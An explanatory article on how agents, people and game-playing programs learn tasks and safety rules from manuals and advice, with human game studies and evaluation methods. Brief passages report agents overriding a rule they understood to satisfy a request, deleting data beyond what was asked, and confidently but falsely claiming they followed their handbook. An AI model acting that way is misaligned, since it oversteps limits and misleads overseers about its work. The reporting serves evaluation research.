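# Agents That Learn Tasks and Safety Rules by Reading Manuals and Documentation

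## What an agent can learn from written instructions

An artificial agent can learn an unfamiliar task by trial and error, or it can first read what people have written about the task. The text might be a game manual, the reference pages for a software interface, a company's refund procedure or a list of chemical hazards. People often rely on such texts. Pharmacists, for example, learn about drug interactions by reading rather than by experiment. The idea of machines learning this way is older than today's chatbots, but for a long time few researchers pursued it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) found that most research had machines follow instructions, and that only a handful of papers used the descriptive prose found in wikis, manuals and books. The researchers expected reading to help most where attempts are scarce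 or expensive and where people can easily put what they know into words.

Large language models have since made it routine for agents to read documents. The open questions are how much a document adds to the agent's existing knowledge, whether it prevents serious mistakes, and what happens when the document is wrong.

### Agents, rewards and episodes

In this field, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and sees the result. Its environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game, a customer database or a warehouse. An episode is one complete run, such as a game from the opening screen to the final score. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action, for example +1 for collecting a coin or −1 for losing a life.

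Reinforcement learning means learning which actions to take from rewards received by trial and error. Its standard formal description has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T (the probability that an action in one state leads to another state), a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for a policy π(a|s), which assigns a probability to each action a in each state s, and tries to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

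r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

This learned policy is unrelated to a written policy, meaning an organisation's rules for its staff or agents.

At the start, the agent typically knows neither T nor R. It learns that lava is fatal by walking into it, usually many times. Luketina and colleagues say that such methods need millions or billions of interactions. Trial and error on this scale only uses electricity in a video game, but it is mostly unacceptable in a hospital or a bank.

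A language-model agent instead relies on a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from a vast collection of it. The model reads the situation and chooses actions by calling tools such as a search function, a command line or a booking system. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes such an agent as a language model in a feedback loop with an external environment, and Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines agents in much the same way. The agent usually receives no rewards while it works, and its weights, the internal numbers set during training, do not change. What it learns from a manual lasts only as long as the manual, or a note about it, remains in the text it is working from.

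### Text supplied and text remembered

A learner's prior knowledge is whatever it believes about a task before acting. The part that comes from reading a text supplied for the task is a textual prior. In language models, this part is hard to separate from the rest because the models have already seen a great deal of documentation in training. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) distinguishes parametric knowledge, which a model acquires in training, from contextual knowledge, which it sees at the time of use. If a coding agent calls a popular library correctly with the library's manual in its context, we can't tell from its success alone whether it took the call from the manual or from thousands of programs in its training data.

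The supplied text can also contradict what the model learned in training. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore the text when this happens. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also lists conflicts between supplied texts and conflicts within a model's memory, where the model answers the same question differently when it is reworded.

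When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, which one the model follows seems to depend a good deal on how the document is written. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a passage with one name clumsily swapped for another looks implausible to a model, while a fluent false passage does not, and the model tends to follow it. Out-of-date manuals belong with the fluent passages, because their text is intact and only the facts have changed.

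### Five kinds of content

The lines in this table come from the manual of an imaginary public swimming pool, where an agent runs the pumps, chemical dosing and entrance gate.

| What the text supplies | Line from the invented manual | Part of the formal problem |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | "Open the main pool to swimmers every morning." | The reward R |
| How things behave | "The heater warms the main pool by half a degree an hour." | The transitions T |
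| What is dangerous | "Acid and pool chlorine give off a poisonous gas when they mix." | T and R together, for outcomes that the agent should never sample |
| Which steps to take | "Stop the pump, set the valve to backwash, restart the pump." | The learned policy π, directly |
| What is forbidden | "Do not drain the pool without the manager's signature." | A constraint: a limit on what the agent may do in pursuit of the goal |

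The goal line is part of the task itself, and without it the agent has nothing to aim at. The heater line only helps, since an agent with a thermometer could work out the rate alone. Real manuals mix these kinds of information. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023) notes that a text may contain both advice on what to do and facts about how the environment behaves. The mixture matters because a list of steps stops working when someone replaces the valve, while the fact about acid and chlorine stays true. An agent that knows the fact can also plan for situations the steps don't cover.

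Dangers and prohibitions are easy to confuse. A danger is a fact about consequences, so an agent could learn it from experience, at the risk of causing harm. Experience often doesn't reveal a prohibition. If a rule requires a signature before opening a drain valve, the valve still opens without one, the water drains at the same speed, and the agent loses no reward. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) make this point about office software, where a tool may accept a command that the agent has no permission to give. An agent can learn such rules almost only from text or a person.

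*Harness-IF* (2026) explains that an agent can break a rule requiring an action only by failing to do it fully, and a rule forbidding an action only by doing it. A monitor that watches only for forbidden actions will therefore miss every failure to do what a rule requires.

### From page to action

According to Luketina and colleagues, an agent using a manual must retrieve the information that is useful at the moment and ground it, which means connecting the words to objects, events and actions in its environment. The agent must still infer what the passage implies in its current situation, and then act on that conclusion. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests finding rules and applying them separately. In one setting, agents must identify the relevant rules in the original documents, and in another they receive the correct rules and only have to apply them.

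The invented pool's manual has the line "After each dose of chlorine, keep the main pool's gate shut for four hours." The agent added chlorine at two in the morning and again at five, so to follow this instruction it must keep the gate shut until nine.

The agent may find the wrong passage. For example, it searches for "chlorine", opens the page on the children's paddling pool, follows the two-hour wait given there, and opens the main gate at seven. Nothing on that page would lead the agent to notice its mistake. A wrong page does less harm when the agent can recognize it as wrong. In a worked example from *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026), an agent looking for a command about the velocity of balls in a physics simulator picked the page "ball property", saw that it dealt with something else, and went back to the list.

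An agent can also find the right instruction but apply it to the wrong object. Suppose the manual says to shut the gate to keep swimmers out, and the control panel lists Gate 1, at the entrance, and Gate 2, a sluice in the drain. If the agent shuts Gate 2, swimmers can still walk in.

An agent makes a different kind of error, one of inference, if it has the right line and the right gate but wrongly counts the four hours from the first dose and opens the gate at six.

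Finally, the agent may get all of this right and still fail to act on it. For example, it may correctly work out that the opening time is nine o'clock, but then run its usual morning routine, which opens every gate at eight.

In each version people swim too soon, so someone who saw only the swimmers could not tell which mistake the agent had made. Yet each mistake would need a very different fix: better search for the first, a clearer label on the panel for the second, a worked example in the manual for the third, and a check inside the morning routine for the last.

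### Faults in the text, and rules the agent understood

An agent that understands its instructions perfectly can still go wrong if they are flawed or don't apply. The four-hour instruction might be false because its author mixed up two products. It might be out of date because the pool switched to a slower disinfectant in spring. It might not make clear whether the automatic top-up at night counts as a dose. Or the agent might have a page on winter closure, which is accurate but irrelevant in July.

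*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that even accurate documentation, if written for people who click through a web interface, can lead an agent that types commands to use needlessly complicated methods. Old rules also tend to remain alongside their replacements, so *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) counts missing rules and outdated copies separately.

When an instruction is false or out of date, careful reading makes the agent err more reliably, because it follows the instruction more faithfully. It helps to check the instruction against a source outside the manual, such as a chlorine sensor or a dated notice about the change.

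An agent can also break a rule it understands. Suppose the pool agent writes in its notes that the gate must stay shut until nine, sees that a swimming club has asked for eight, and opens at eight. In the failure with the morning routine, the rule was lost along the way, but here the agent had the correct rule in view and followed the request instead. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) describes this pattern, and a stranger one in which the agent runs the check that a rule requires and then acts against the result. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) likewise traces some failures to how agents turn available information into action.

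To tell such cases from misreadings, a researcher needs evidence of what the agent understood before it acted. Lee and colleagues use a program to check whether the rule appeared in the output of the agent's tools, and a second language model to check whether the agent wrote the rule down in its reasoning. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because an agent can copy out a rule without seeing that it applies. If the agent did understand the rule, a better manual will probably change little. *HANDBOOK.md* favours hard controls outside the model, which at the pool would mean a lock that no command can open before the timer runs out.

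### Which comparisons show that reading helped

The basic comparison is with a no-text baseline: the same agent on the same task without the document. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, design entrance exams for skill files, which are short written procedures that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The agent attempts every exam task both with and without the file, in identical surroundings and in random order. If it makes r attempts each way at task i, and Y is the score of an attempt, the result for that task is

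Dᵢ = (1/r) × [sum of Y with the file − sum of Y without it]

and the average of Dᵢ over many tasks estimates what the file adds. Comparing like with like removes the noise that comes from some tasks being harder than others. Running both versions during the same period matters too. The company that supplies the model may change it, and a researcher who reused last month's baseline would then credit the document with the change. Chettupalli and Dingari also generate the exam tasks only after the author has submitted the file, so that nobody can pass by writing the answers into it.

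A no-text baseline can't show whether an agent used a text's meaning, because extra text may change the agent's behaviour whatever its content, for example by making it more careful or by crowding out something it knew. The scrambled-text control addresses this by giving the same agent a text with the same words but no usable meaning. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, uses a related control, replacing guidance on data analysis with a coherent guide to office supplies of almost exactly the same length. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a subtler one for agents that read a predicted outcome for each available action. It assigns each prediction to a different action, so every sentence stays plausible but no longer describes the action it is paired with.

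None of these texts is neutral. Huang calls the office-supply guide a control rather than a harmless placebo, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* treats it as a general rule that any supplied passage, relevant or not, suppresses some of what a model knows. Researchers therefore need to compare a manual with both scrambled text and an empty page. If an agent does better with the manual than with scrambled text, but no better than with an empty page, the manual has only done less harm than the scrambled text.

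The remaining comparison tests a wrong or stale manual against a corrected one, ideally with only one line changed, to show whether the agent's behavior depends on the content. In an invented example, the pool agent keeps the gate shut long enough on 40% of mornings with no manual, 45% with a scrambled one, 80% with the correct one and 15% with a stale one. The correct manual adds 40 percentage points, 35 of which depend on its meaning. The stale manual lowers the result by 25 points compared with no manual. If the stale manual had also produced 80%, the agent would have to be relying on something else, perhaps memory or a sensor.

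Transcripts can supplement scores as evidence that an agent used a text. *Studying Without a Syllabus* (2026) counts a text as used if the agent opened its contents, explicitly used it as a guide, or applied a specific fact from it. A generic tactic that any competent agent might have tried does not count. Huang deletes sections of a document and reruns the tasks to learn which part affected the results.

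### Why safety needs its own measure

An agent can complete a task and still do harm. *OSGuard* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear the YouTube entries from a browser's history. The agent can delete only those entries, or it can delete unrelated ones too. Both runs pass a test that checks only for leftover YouTube entries.

A low count of violations can mislead just as badly, because an agent that never acts breaks no prohibitions. For each robot manipulation run, *SafeStage* (2026) records whether the robot reached the goal (S = 1 or 0) and whether it violated a safety condition (V = 1 or 0). The average of S is the success rate, and the average of V is the violation rate. The average of S(1 − V) is the rate of safe success, and the average of SV is the rate of unsafe success. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) divides failures in the same way, which distinguishes a robot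 that stopped in time from one that broke something and still didn't reach the goal.

Success rate, violation rate and safe success rate can each fail to rank agents sensibly when used alone. In an invented example, three agents each decide whether to open a pool on 100 mornings. The first opens it on 90 mornings, 30 of them too soon after a chemical dose. The second opens it on 60 mornings, never too soon, and the third never opens it. Their success rates are 90%, 60% and 0%, and their violation rates are 30%, 0% and 0%. The first two tie on safe success at 60%, although only the first let people into unsafe water.

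Excessive caution needs a separate test. Lee and colleagues include versions of their tasks in which the same action breaks no rule. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) pairs cases that differ in one fact, such as whether an approval exists. An agent that understands the rule should act in one case and refrain in the other.

System logs are a better basis for scoring violations than the agent's own account. *HANDBOOK.md* reports that failed runs nearly always end with the agent confidently declaring that it followed the handbook. For agents that learn by trial and error, the count must also include violations made during learning, because an agent that never touches lava once trained may have touched it many times before then.

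## How people use prior knowledge and manuals in unfamiliar video games

Researchers who study how people learn often use unfamiliar video games, because they can change what a player sees or reads beforehand without changing the rest of the task. The Atari game Frostbite has been a standard example since *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) presented learning it as a challenge problem for AI. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must stay out of the water.

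### Frostbite with and without the manual

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, recruited paid players online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each of them an Atari game they had never played. The researchers told them the controls, asked them to play for at least 15 minutes, and left them to work out everything else. They compared the players with a Double Deep Q-Network (DDQN), a reinforcement learner whose neural network estimates from the screen image how much reward each action will eventually bring.

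People did better than random play within a minute. In all four games studied, they needed only a few minutes to pass the score that DDQN reached after 115 hours, and in three they matched a professional game tester within 15 minutes. In Frostbite and Venture, they also passed the score DDQN reached after 920 hours. The researchers had picked those two games because people outperform DDQN in them, and added Amidar and Stargunner, where DDQN ends up ahead, for balance.

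Comparing hours of play overstates the difference in learning ability, because DDQN must also learn to see. A fairer comparison is how fast each improves from the same score. DDQN took 69 hours to get from its 46-hour score to its 115-hour score, while people passed both scores within minutes. People still have an advantage in this comparison, because they bring motor skills, lifelong experience with solid objects and, in many cases, years of playing other video games.

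For Frostbite, the researchers also compared the first-episode scores of four groups:

| Condition | Players | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal game, no help | 71 | 356 | 167 to 545 |
| Animals blurred on the screen | 63 | 417 | 216 to 618 |
| Watched another player's game first (86 seconds) | 72 | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 |
| Read the original manual first | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 |

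Blurring made no significant difference (p = 0.66), but the video and the manual both clearly helped. Players without help needed about five minutes to reach roughly 1,000 points. The manual seems to have helped more than the video, but the 704-point gap is uncertain. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a range of −140 to 1,550 points.

EveryGameGoing, a website about old games, carries what appears to be the manual's text. Each jump onto a white floe adds a block to the igloo and turns the floe blue. Blue floes add no blocks, but they become white again once all four rows have turned blue. When the igloo is complete, a door appears. Geese, crabs and clams push the player into the sea. A newcomer could hardly guess most of this from the picture. Tsividis and colleagues point out that real birds are far too light to push a person.

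Both the video and the manual helped players. They could have copied the moves in the video, but the manual contains no demonstration, so the researchers cautiously suggest that readers used it to build a model of how the game works and then planned with that model. Their caution seems right, because the manual also gives direct advice, such as avoiding the crabs, which a reader could follow without a model. The study also had no scrambled-text control. A questionnaire before play checked that readers had understood the rules, so the result applies to a manual that people have read with some care. The comparison uses points, so it doesn't show whether readers also lost fewer lives.

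### A platform game with its pictures changed

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) gave players no text and changed the game's appearance. In their browser game, a small figure climbs ladders, picks up a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The versions below all have the same structure, reward and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version, told only to finish quickly using the arrow keys.

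| Version | What players saw | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Recognisable objects | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Masked meanings | Plain coloured blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Reversed meanings | A coin for the enemy, ice cream for the spikes, fire for the ladders, and dangerous-looking things for the key and door | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Hidden objects | Coloured blocks along every platform, most of them decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
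| All object cues masked | No visual clue to objects, platforms or ladders | about 20 | 40 |

Players took 42% longer when pictures had misleading, reversed meanings than when they were masked (p < 0.05). Presumably players test a plain block without assuming it is safe or dangerous, but they walk straight into ice cream and avoid fire, even though the fire is the only way up.

Dividing deaths by minutes gives 1.8 deaths per minute in the original game and between 2.0 and 2.6 in the altered ones, so most of the extra deaths came from playing longer rather than more recklessly. Players of the altered games mainly lost their sense of where to go. In the original game nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did when meanings were masked.

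The figures for the last version are the least reliable. Many people gave up, the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep others playing, and many of those who finished reported that they had memorised their way through. The researchers then built a still harder version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and struggled with it themselves despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

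Dubey and colleagues ran a reinforcement learner to check that the new pictures weren't just harder to see. They used a similar but simpler game because the full game was too hard for it. The learner is curiosity-driven, meaning that it rewards itself for reaching situations it can't yet predict. In one pair of versions, 40 people needed about 3,000 key presses with normal pictures and another 40 needed about 6,500 with altered ones, while the learner needed around 4 million actions for either. Masking meanings, hiding objects and disguising platforms made no significant difference to the learner, but it took nearly twice as long when no two platforms or ladders looked alike. The researchers attribute the slowdown to its convolutional network, which treats similar-looking patches of an image alike and so has one piece of prior knowledge built in. These averages cover only successful runs.

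Correct guesses can also lower a player's score. In another small game, 30 people assumed that a princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. They were right, but the empty space around her contained hidden rewards, and an agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Does it help to know what the objects are?

The two studies at first appear to contradict each other. Blurring the objects in Frostbite did not hurt players' performance, but masking them in the platform game more than doubled the playing time. Tsividis and colleagues concluded that knowledge of particular things, such as birds and ice, plays a minimal role in fast learning.

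Differences in what each team hid explain much of the conflict. In the Frostbite paper, the blur covered only the birds, fish, crabs and clams, according to a footnote. The water, ice floes and igloo stayed recognisable, so players could still see where to stand, where not to fall and what they were building. Dubey and colleagues masked the key and the door, which together reveal the whole plan of the game.

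The hidden objects also differ in how much recognising them helps the player. A key next to a locked door works in the game as it does in life. A bird might be food or a threat, but nothing about real birds suggests that this one pushes the player into the sea, so blurring it removes little useful information.

The measures also differ. Frostbite awards points from the first successful jump, and a first episode can end before the animals matter much. The platform game gives no reward until the player reaches the door, so every wrong guess before then adds to the total time.

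The Frostbite result is also statistically uncertain. The published intervals imply that blurring changed the average score by between −215 and +337 points. A loss of 215 points would be 60% of the normal score, so the experiment can't rule out a large drop. A better test would also blur the floes and the igloo, and use more players.

The studies agree that general knowledge is important. Hiding which things were objects, or making similar things look different (7.6 minutes), hurt players of the platform game more than hiding what the objects were. Tsividis and colleagues likewise expected people to rely mostly on broad assumptions, such as that the world consists of lasting objects whose properties one can learn by watching them.

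### A machine that writes its own rulebook

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tested whether those broad assumptions could produce human learning speed without recognisable pictures. They used 300 people and 90 simple games in which every object was a plain coloured square, and the colours changed from player to player. People still typically learned a game within a few hundred actions, so recognising objects can't be necessary for fast learning, even if it helps.

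The researchers' own agent, EMPA, learns by theory-based reinforcement learning. Its world model is a short program that lists the kinds of object in the game, what happens when two kinds touch, and how the player wins or loses. For each candidate rulebook θ, EMPA works out how probable it is given the observed states s and its own actions a:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) × p(θ)

EMPA treats all rulebooks as equally likely before play, then ranks them by how well each one predicts what happened. If the player's square touches a green square and vanishes, any rulebook in which green is harmless drops down the ranking. EMPA then plans how to produce contacts it hasn't seen yet, using its best current rulebook to simulate the results of possible moves. When the researchers replaced this exploration with random tries, the agent failed badly at many games.

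Each learner's efficiency score was the share of levels it completed multiplied by the number of levels it completed per step. EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, while DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67. People and EMPA usually touched a deadly kind of object a handful of times before learning to avoid it, while DDQN did so hundreds or thousands of times.

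EMPA had considerable help, because it received a list of objects and positions rather than an image, and its rulebooks were in the same description language as the games. Its results are therefore good evidence that the right assumptions plus planning are enough to learn as fast as people do, but weaker evidence that people learn the same way. Pouncy and Gershman (2022), in *Inductive biases in theory-based reinforcement learning*, found that people also have expectations about what a game's rules are likely to contain, and that adding these expectations to an agent like EMPA made it learn more like a person. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) describes EMPA's planning as prohibitively slow in complex environments.

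A manual would give this kind of agent some of the game's rules before it starts playing. *Language and Experience* (2025) reports that agents given the true model of the world solved most of the paper's test games within their first life.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Conventional reinforcement learning agents still adapt poorly when a familiar game changes. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, trained agents on Atari games and then made the games easier, for instance by lining up Frostbite's ice floes and holding them still. The agents' scores generally fell. In the same study, 128 people who had practised for only 10 to 15 minutes adapted far better.

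Language models, like people, bring a great deal of prior knowledge to a new game. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 people with eight reasoning models on games made of anonymous coloured objects. Most of the models took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, but the best model solved 65% of levels, compared with 75% for people. On repeat attempts, some models replayed their first winning route move for move, even when they had already described a shorter one. The conditions weren't identical, since people had 60 seconds per level, while the models had a step budget and a prompt with general hints about such games.

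In at least one prominent test using games without instructions, people no longer learn faster than AI. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of puzzle games with no text, stated goal or familiar symbols such as keys or flowers. People could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning.

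Prior knowledge also makes machines vulnerable to misleading appearances, as it did Dubey's players. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026), a model trained on images and text chooses which past experiences a reinforcement learner should practice more. The researchers changed only the pictures this model saw, drawing keys as lava or covering everything in abstract patterns. In both cases the learner learned more slowly and succeeded less often, even though its own view of the game stayed the same. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models playing ARC-AGI-3, where a wrong first idea of the game shapes every later action and so reinforces itself.

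The closest machine counterpart to the Frostbite manual is in *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026), a set of 70 text games with hidden rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of them unaided. With a short written description of the rules and the winning condition, it won 69 and almost stopped using the games' practice mode. The description left out all strategy and sequences of moves, so this is better evidence than the Frostbite manual that a text can help by supplying a model of the game. Without the rules, Gemini took about as many steps as human players on the levels that both beat (46 and 49 on average).

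In some games, knowing the rules isn't enough to play well. A newcomer to Othello who understands the rules will often choose the move that flips the most discs, which tends to be a poor one. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, followed people and language-model agents through repeated play of Othello and two other games where tempting moves tend to be poor. People moved fairly steadily from the tempting moves to stronger ones, while the agents' improvements were erratic and often didn't last.

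## Advice passed from one player to the next

The Frostbite manual was complete and correct, but most practical advice comes from someone who has tried a task but understood only part of it and perhaps misunderstood the rest. *Language and Experience* tested how well people and a computer agent learn from such advice, using games in which each player left a written message for the next.

### Ten games and three groups of players

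The ten games consist of coloured squares on a grid, and players must discover what each colour does and how to win. In *avoidGeorge*, for example, a pursuer turns green squares purple, and the player wins by keeping some green until time runs out.

The researchers recruited 122 people online and analysed the results of 120, excluding two who completed no levels in most of their games. Each person played five of the ten games, with 15 lives to complete each game's four levels. Forty people played without advice. Another 40 read a message from one of those players before each game, and the remaining 40 read a message from the researchers' own agent, which had also learned the game alone. The message stayed visible during play. Writers earned a bonus when their reader did well, but the researchers warned readers that a message might contain mistakes.

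The agent then played under the same three conditions, with the same messages. No group read an irrelevant or scrambled text, so the averages alone don't establish that the meaning of the messages helped readers. The evidence that it did comes from how readers acted after reading particular lines.

### How the agent turns a message into evidence

The agent builds on the approach of EMPA, which ranks candidate rulebooks by how well they predict what happens in the game. The new agent treats a message as a second kind of evidence about the rules. If T is a candidate rulebook, E is the agent's experience and L is the message, then

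P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

Each rulebook is a short program that can run as a playable game. The last term, P(T), is the probability the agent assigns to a rulebook before seeing or reading anything. It is higher for rulebooks with few rules. For instance, the agent starts by assuming only a 25% chance that any two kinds of object affect each other.

To estimate P(E | T), the agent returns to an earlier point in the game, simulates its action 20 times under the rules of T, and counts how often E, the event it actually saw, occurs.

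P(L | T) is the probability that someone who believed rulebook T would write message L. To estimate it, the researchers give a language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, a description of T, ask it to advise a future player, and calculate the probability that it would produce the exact words of L. For example, "avoid yellow at all cost!" is more probable if yellow kills the player in T. The probability of any exact sentence is tiny, but the agent only needs to compare it across rulebooks.

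A game with five kinds of objects has more than 10²⁰ possible rulebooks, so the agent keeps 20 at a time. It regularly drops the weak ones, copies the strong ones, and tries changing one rule in each. It always keeps a change that makes the rulebook more probable. If a change makes the rulebook half as probable, the agent keeps it half the time, which helps it avoid settling too early on a poor idea. The language model also answers multiple-choice questions about the message, such as what happens when the player touches yellow, and its answers influence which changes the agent tries first. The agent revises its rulebooks every 20 steps, and more thoroughly after a death or when a new kind of object appears.

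To decide what to do, the agent lists the contacts it could cause between objects. It values a contact more if the contact should help win the game, or if the 20 rulebooks give different outcomes for it. The agent then plans ten moves at a time by simulating them under its most probable rulebook, scoring a win as +100 and a loss as −100. It also runs shorter simulations to check whether it is about to die. After a game, the same language model turns the agent's best rulebook into advice.

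The agent has the same head start over people as EMPA, since it doesn't have to make sense of an image.

### What the advice changed

Both people and the agent learned faster with advice. The learning score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many levels a player completed with how soon they completed them.

| Learner | Median attempts without advice | Median attempts with a person's advice | Gain in learning score from a person's advice | Gain in learning score from the agent's advice |
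|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 2.25 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Agent | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.04 | 0.088 |

People learned about equally well from advice written by people and advice written by the agent, with no statistically significant difference between the two gains. The agent learned clearly better from messages written by another copy of itself than from people's messages. People often included comparisons such as "orange is like terminator", tips on how to approach the game, or remarks about their own confusion, which the agent had trouble using. Other copies also learned more from advice the agent wrote from recordings of people's play than from those people's own messages, which suggests that the problem was how people wrote rather than what they knew.

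In *avoidGeorge* and three other games, people and agents who had read warnings died between 37% and 67% less often. Those are four games out of ten, so the typical reduction may be smaller. Facts about how a game works also helped. In *relational*, where players make new objects by pushing others together, readers who knew this was possible found the essential combinations 43% to 83% faster. People gained little from advice in games that depend on quick reactions.

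The researchers found errors in 11% of the messages. Some are easy to discover, such as the advice in *relational* to push blue squares into orange ones, when the right target was yellow. A reader who tries this soon sees that it doesn't win the game. But one message about *avoidGeorge* contained a warning against green blocks, which are harmless. The person and the agent who received it touched no green blocks in their first three episodes, while other players touched them five times on average. This single case doesn't show that avoiding the blocks made the readers lose lives or levels, but it is good evidence that they acted on the meaning of the text. The person did so despite the general caution about mistakes.

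Advice helped least when LLaMA-3.1-70B played the games directly, with a scratchpad for notes but without the system for testing rulebooks. It never completed more than one level of any game, and in seven of the ten games it often completed none. With advice, it solved the first level in only three games, which was not a significant improvement. The researchers read its reasoning and saw that it had trouble working out rules, making plans and carrying them out, and a message about the rules can fix only the first of these problems.

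That language model dates from 2024, and its failure is a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, won nearly every game in *DiG-bench* once it had a description of the rules. But small models still explore badly. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let language-model agents explore freely and measured the share of important places, objects and states they discovered. Qwen3-4B found 28.5%, and small models often got stuck in loops or stopped early.

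### Chains of players with two lives each

Advice can become good without an expert, because each player can improve a little on the previous player's message. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person had two lives per game, then passed a message to the next person in the chain. The text box already held the message they had inherited, so they could add to it, correct it or leave it alone.

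The first players in the chains completed almost 20 levels across ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more on average. Chains usually reached a given level after about as many lives as people in an earlier experiment who had played alone with unlimited lives, and games that were slow to learn for one group were slow for the other (r = 0.87). A written message seems to have preserved nearly as much as a player's own memory would have. The comparison isn't perfect, because someone with unlimited lives may take more risks.

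The typical message grew from two sentences to six. Successful players edited it most, and about 80% of the changes were additions. Sentences about winning and losing appeared mostly in the first generation, while general strategies, such as avoiding corners where blocks get stuck, became more common later. Because the message was kept from one player to the next, a chain could recover from a weak player. Sometimes one person beat the whole game, the next failed the first level, and the person after that, reading much the same message, beat the whole game again.

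*Language and Experience* repeated the experiment with its agent, using ten generations with two lives each. Performance rose in eight of the ten games, and the first generation had already mastered the other two. Later generations occasionally did worse in *relational* and in a shooting game called *plaqueAttack*. In *relational*, one wrong push can make a level impossible, so even an agent that knows every rule may waste both lives.

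### Why a false warning lasts longer than a false assurance

An invented example shows how one line of advice changes what a player believes and does. Suppose a player thinks there is a 0.25 chance that green squares are deadly. If they are deadly, there is a 0.7 chance that the previous player's message contains a warning about them. If they are harmless, the chance of a warning is only 0.05, for the occasional writer who got it wrong. After reading a warning, the player should believe that green is deadly with probability

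(0.25 × 0.7) / (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.05) = 0.175 / 0.2125 ≈ 0.82

A message might instead contain an assurance that green is safe (probability 0.05 if green is deadly, 0.35 if it is harmless), or it might not mention green (0.25 if deadly, 0.6 if harmless). Suppose also that a player who touches a deadly square loses one life, and a player who touches a harmless one opens a shortcut worth as much as a life. A player who thinks only about the next move will then touch green whenever the probability that it is deadly is below 0.5.

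| Line about green | Belief that green is deadly | Next move | What happens if the player is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.82 | Avoids it | Nothing, so the belief stays at 0.82 |
| None | 0.12 | Touches it | The player dies and the belief rises to 1 |
| Assurance | 0.05 | Touches it | The player dies and the belief rises to 1 |

A player who has read a false warning about an object never touches it, and so never learns that it is safe, even though a single touch would show this. False assurances are easier to discover, because a player who trusts one touches the object and has an accident.

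The agent in *Language and Experience* probably avoided the green blocks for the same reason. If all 20 of its rulebooks list green as deadly, the agent expects to learn nothing by touching a green block. Even if a few rulebooks differ, the agent plans with the most probable one, and every simulated path through a green block ends in a death worth −100.

A more patient player would also consider future uses of the shortcut. In the invented example, a test would be worth the risk if the player could use the shortcut about five times or more, because the odds that green is deadly are 14 to 3. But even learners who weigh future benefits perfectly end up too fearful more often than too bold. Meacham and Bergstrom (2016), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, proved this for an imaginary fox that digs up burrows, each holding either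 a rabbit, worth +1, or a badger, worth −1. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in good country and three quarters in bad country. The fox doesn't know which country it lives in, and it learns only from the burrows it digs up.

With these numbers, the best strategy is to give up once the fox has met two more badgers than rabbits. In good country, the chance of this ever happening is (0.25/0.75)² = 1/9, which matches the 11.1% of foxes there that wrongly believed they were in bad country after 20 burrows. Only 0.2% of the foxes in bad country made the opposite mistake, because a fox that keeps digging there soon meets more badgers. Making the foxes more optimistic would correct some false beliefs but lower their average payoff.

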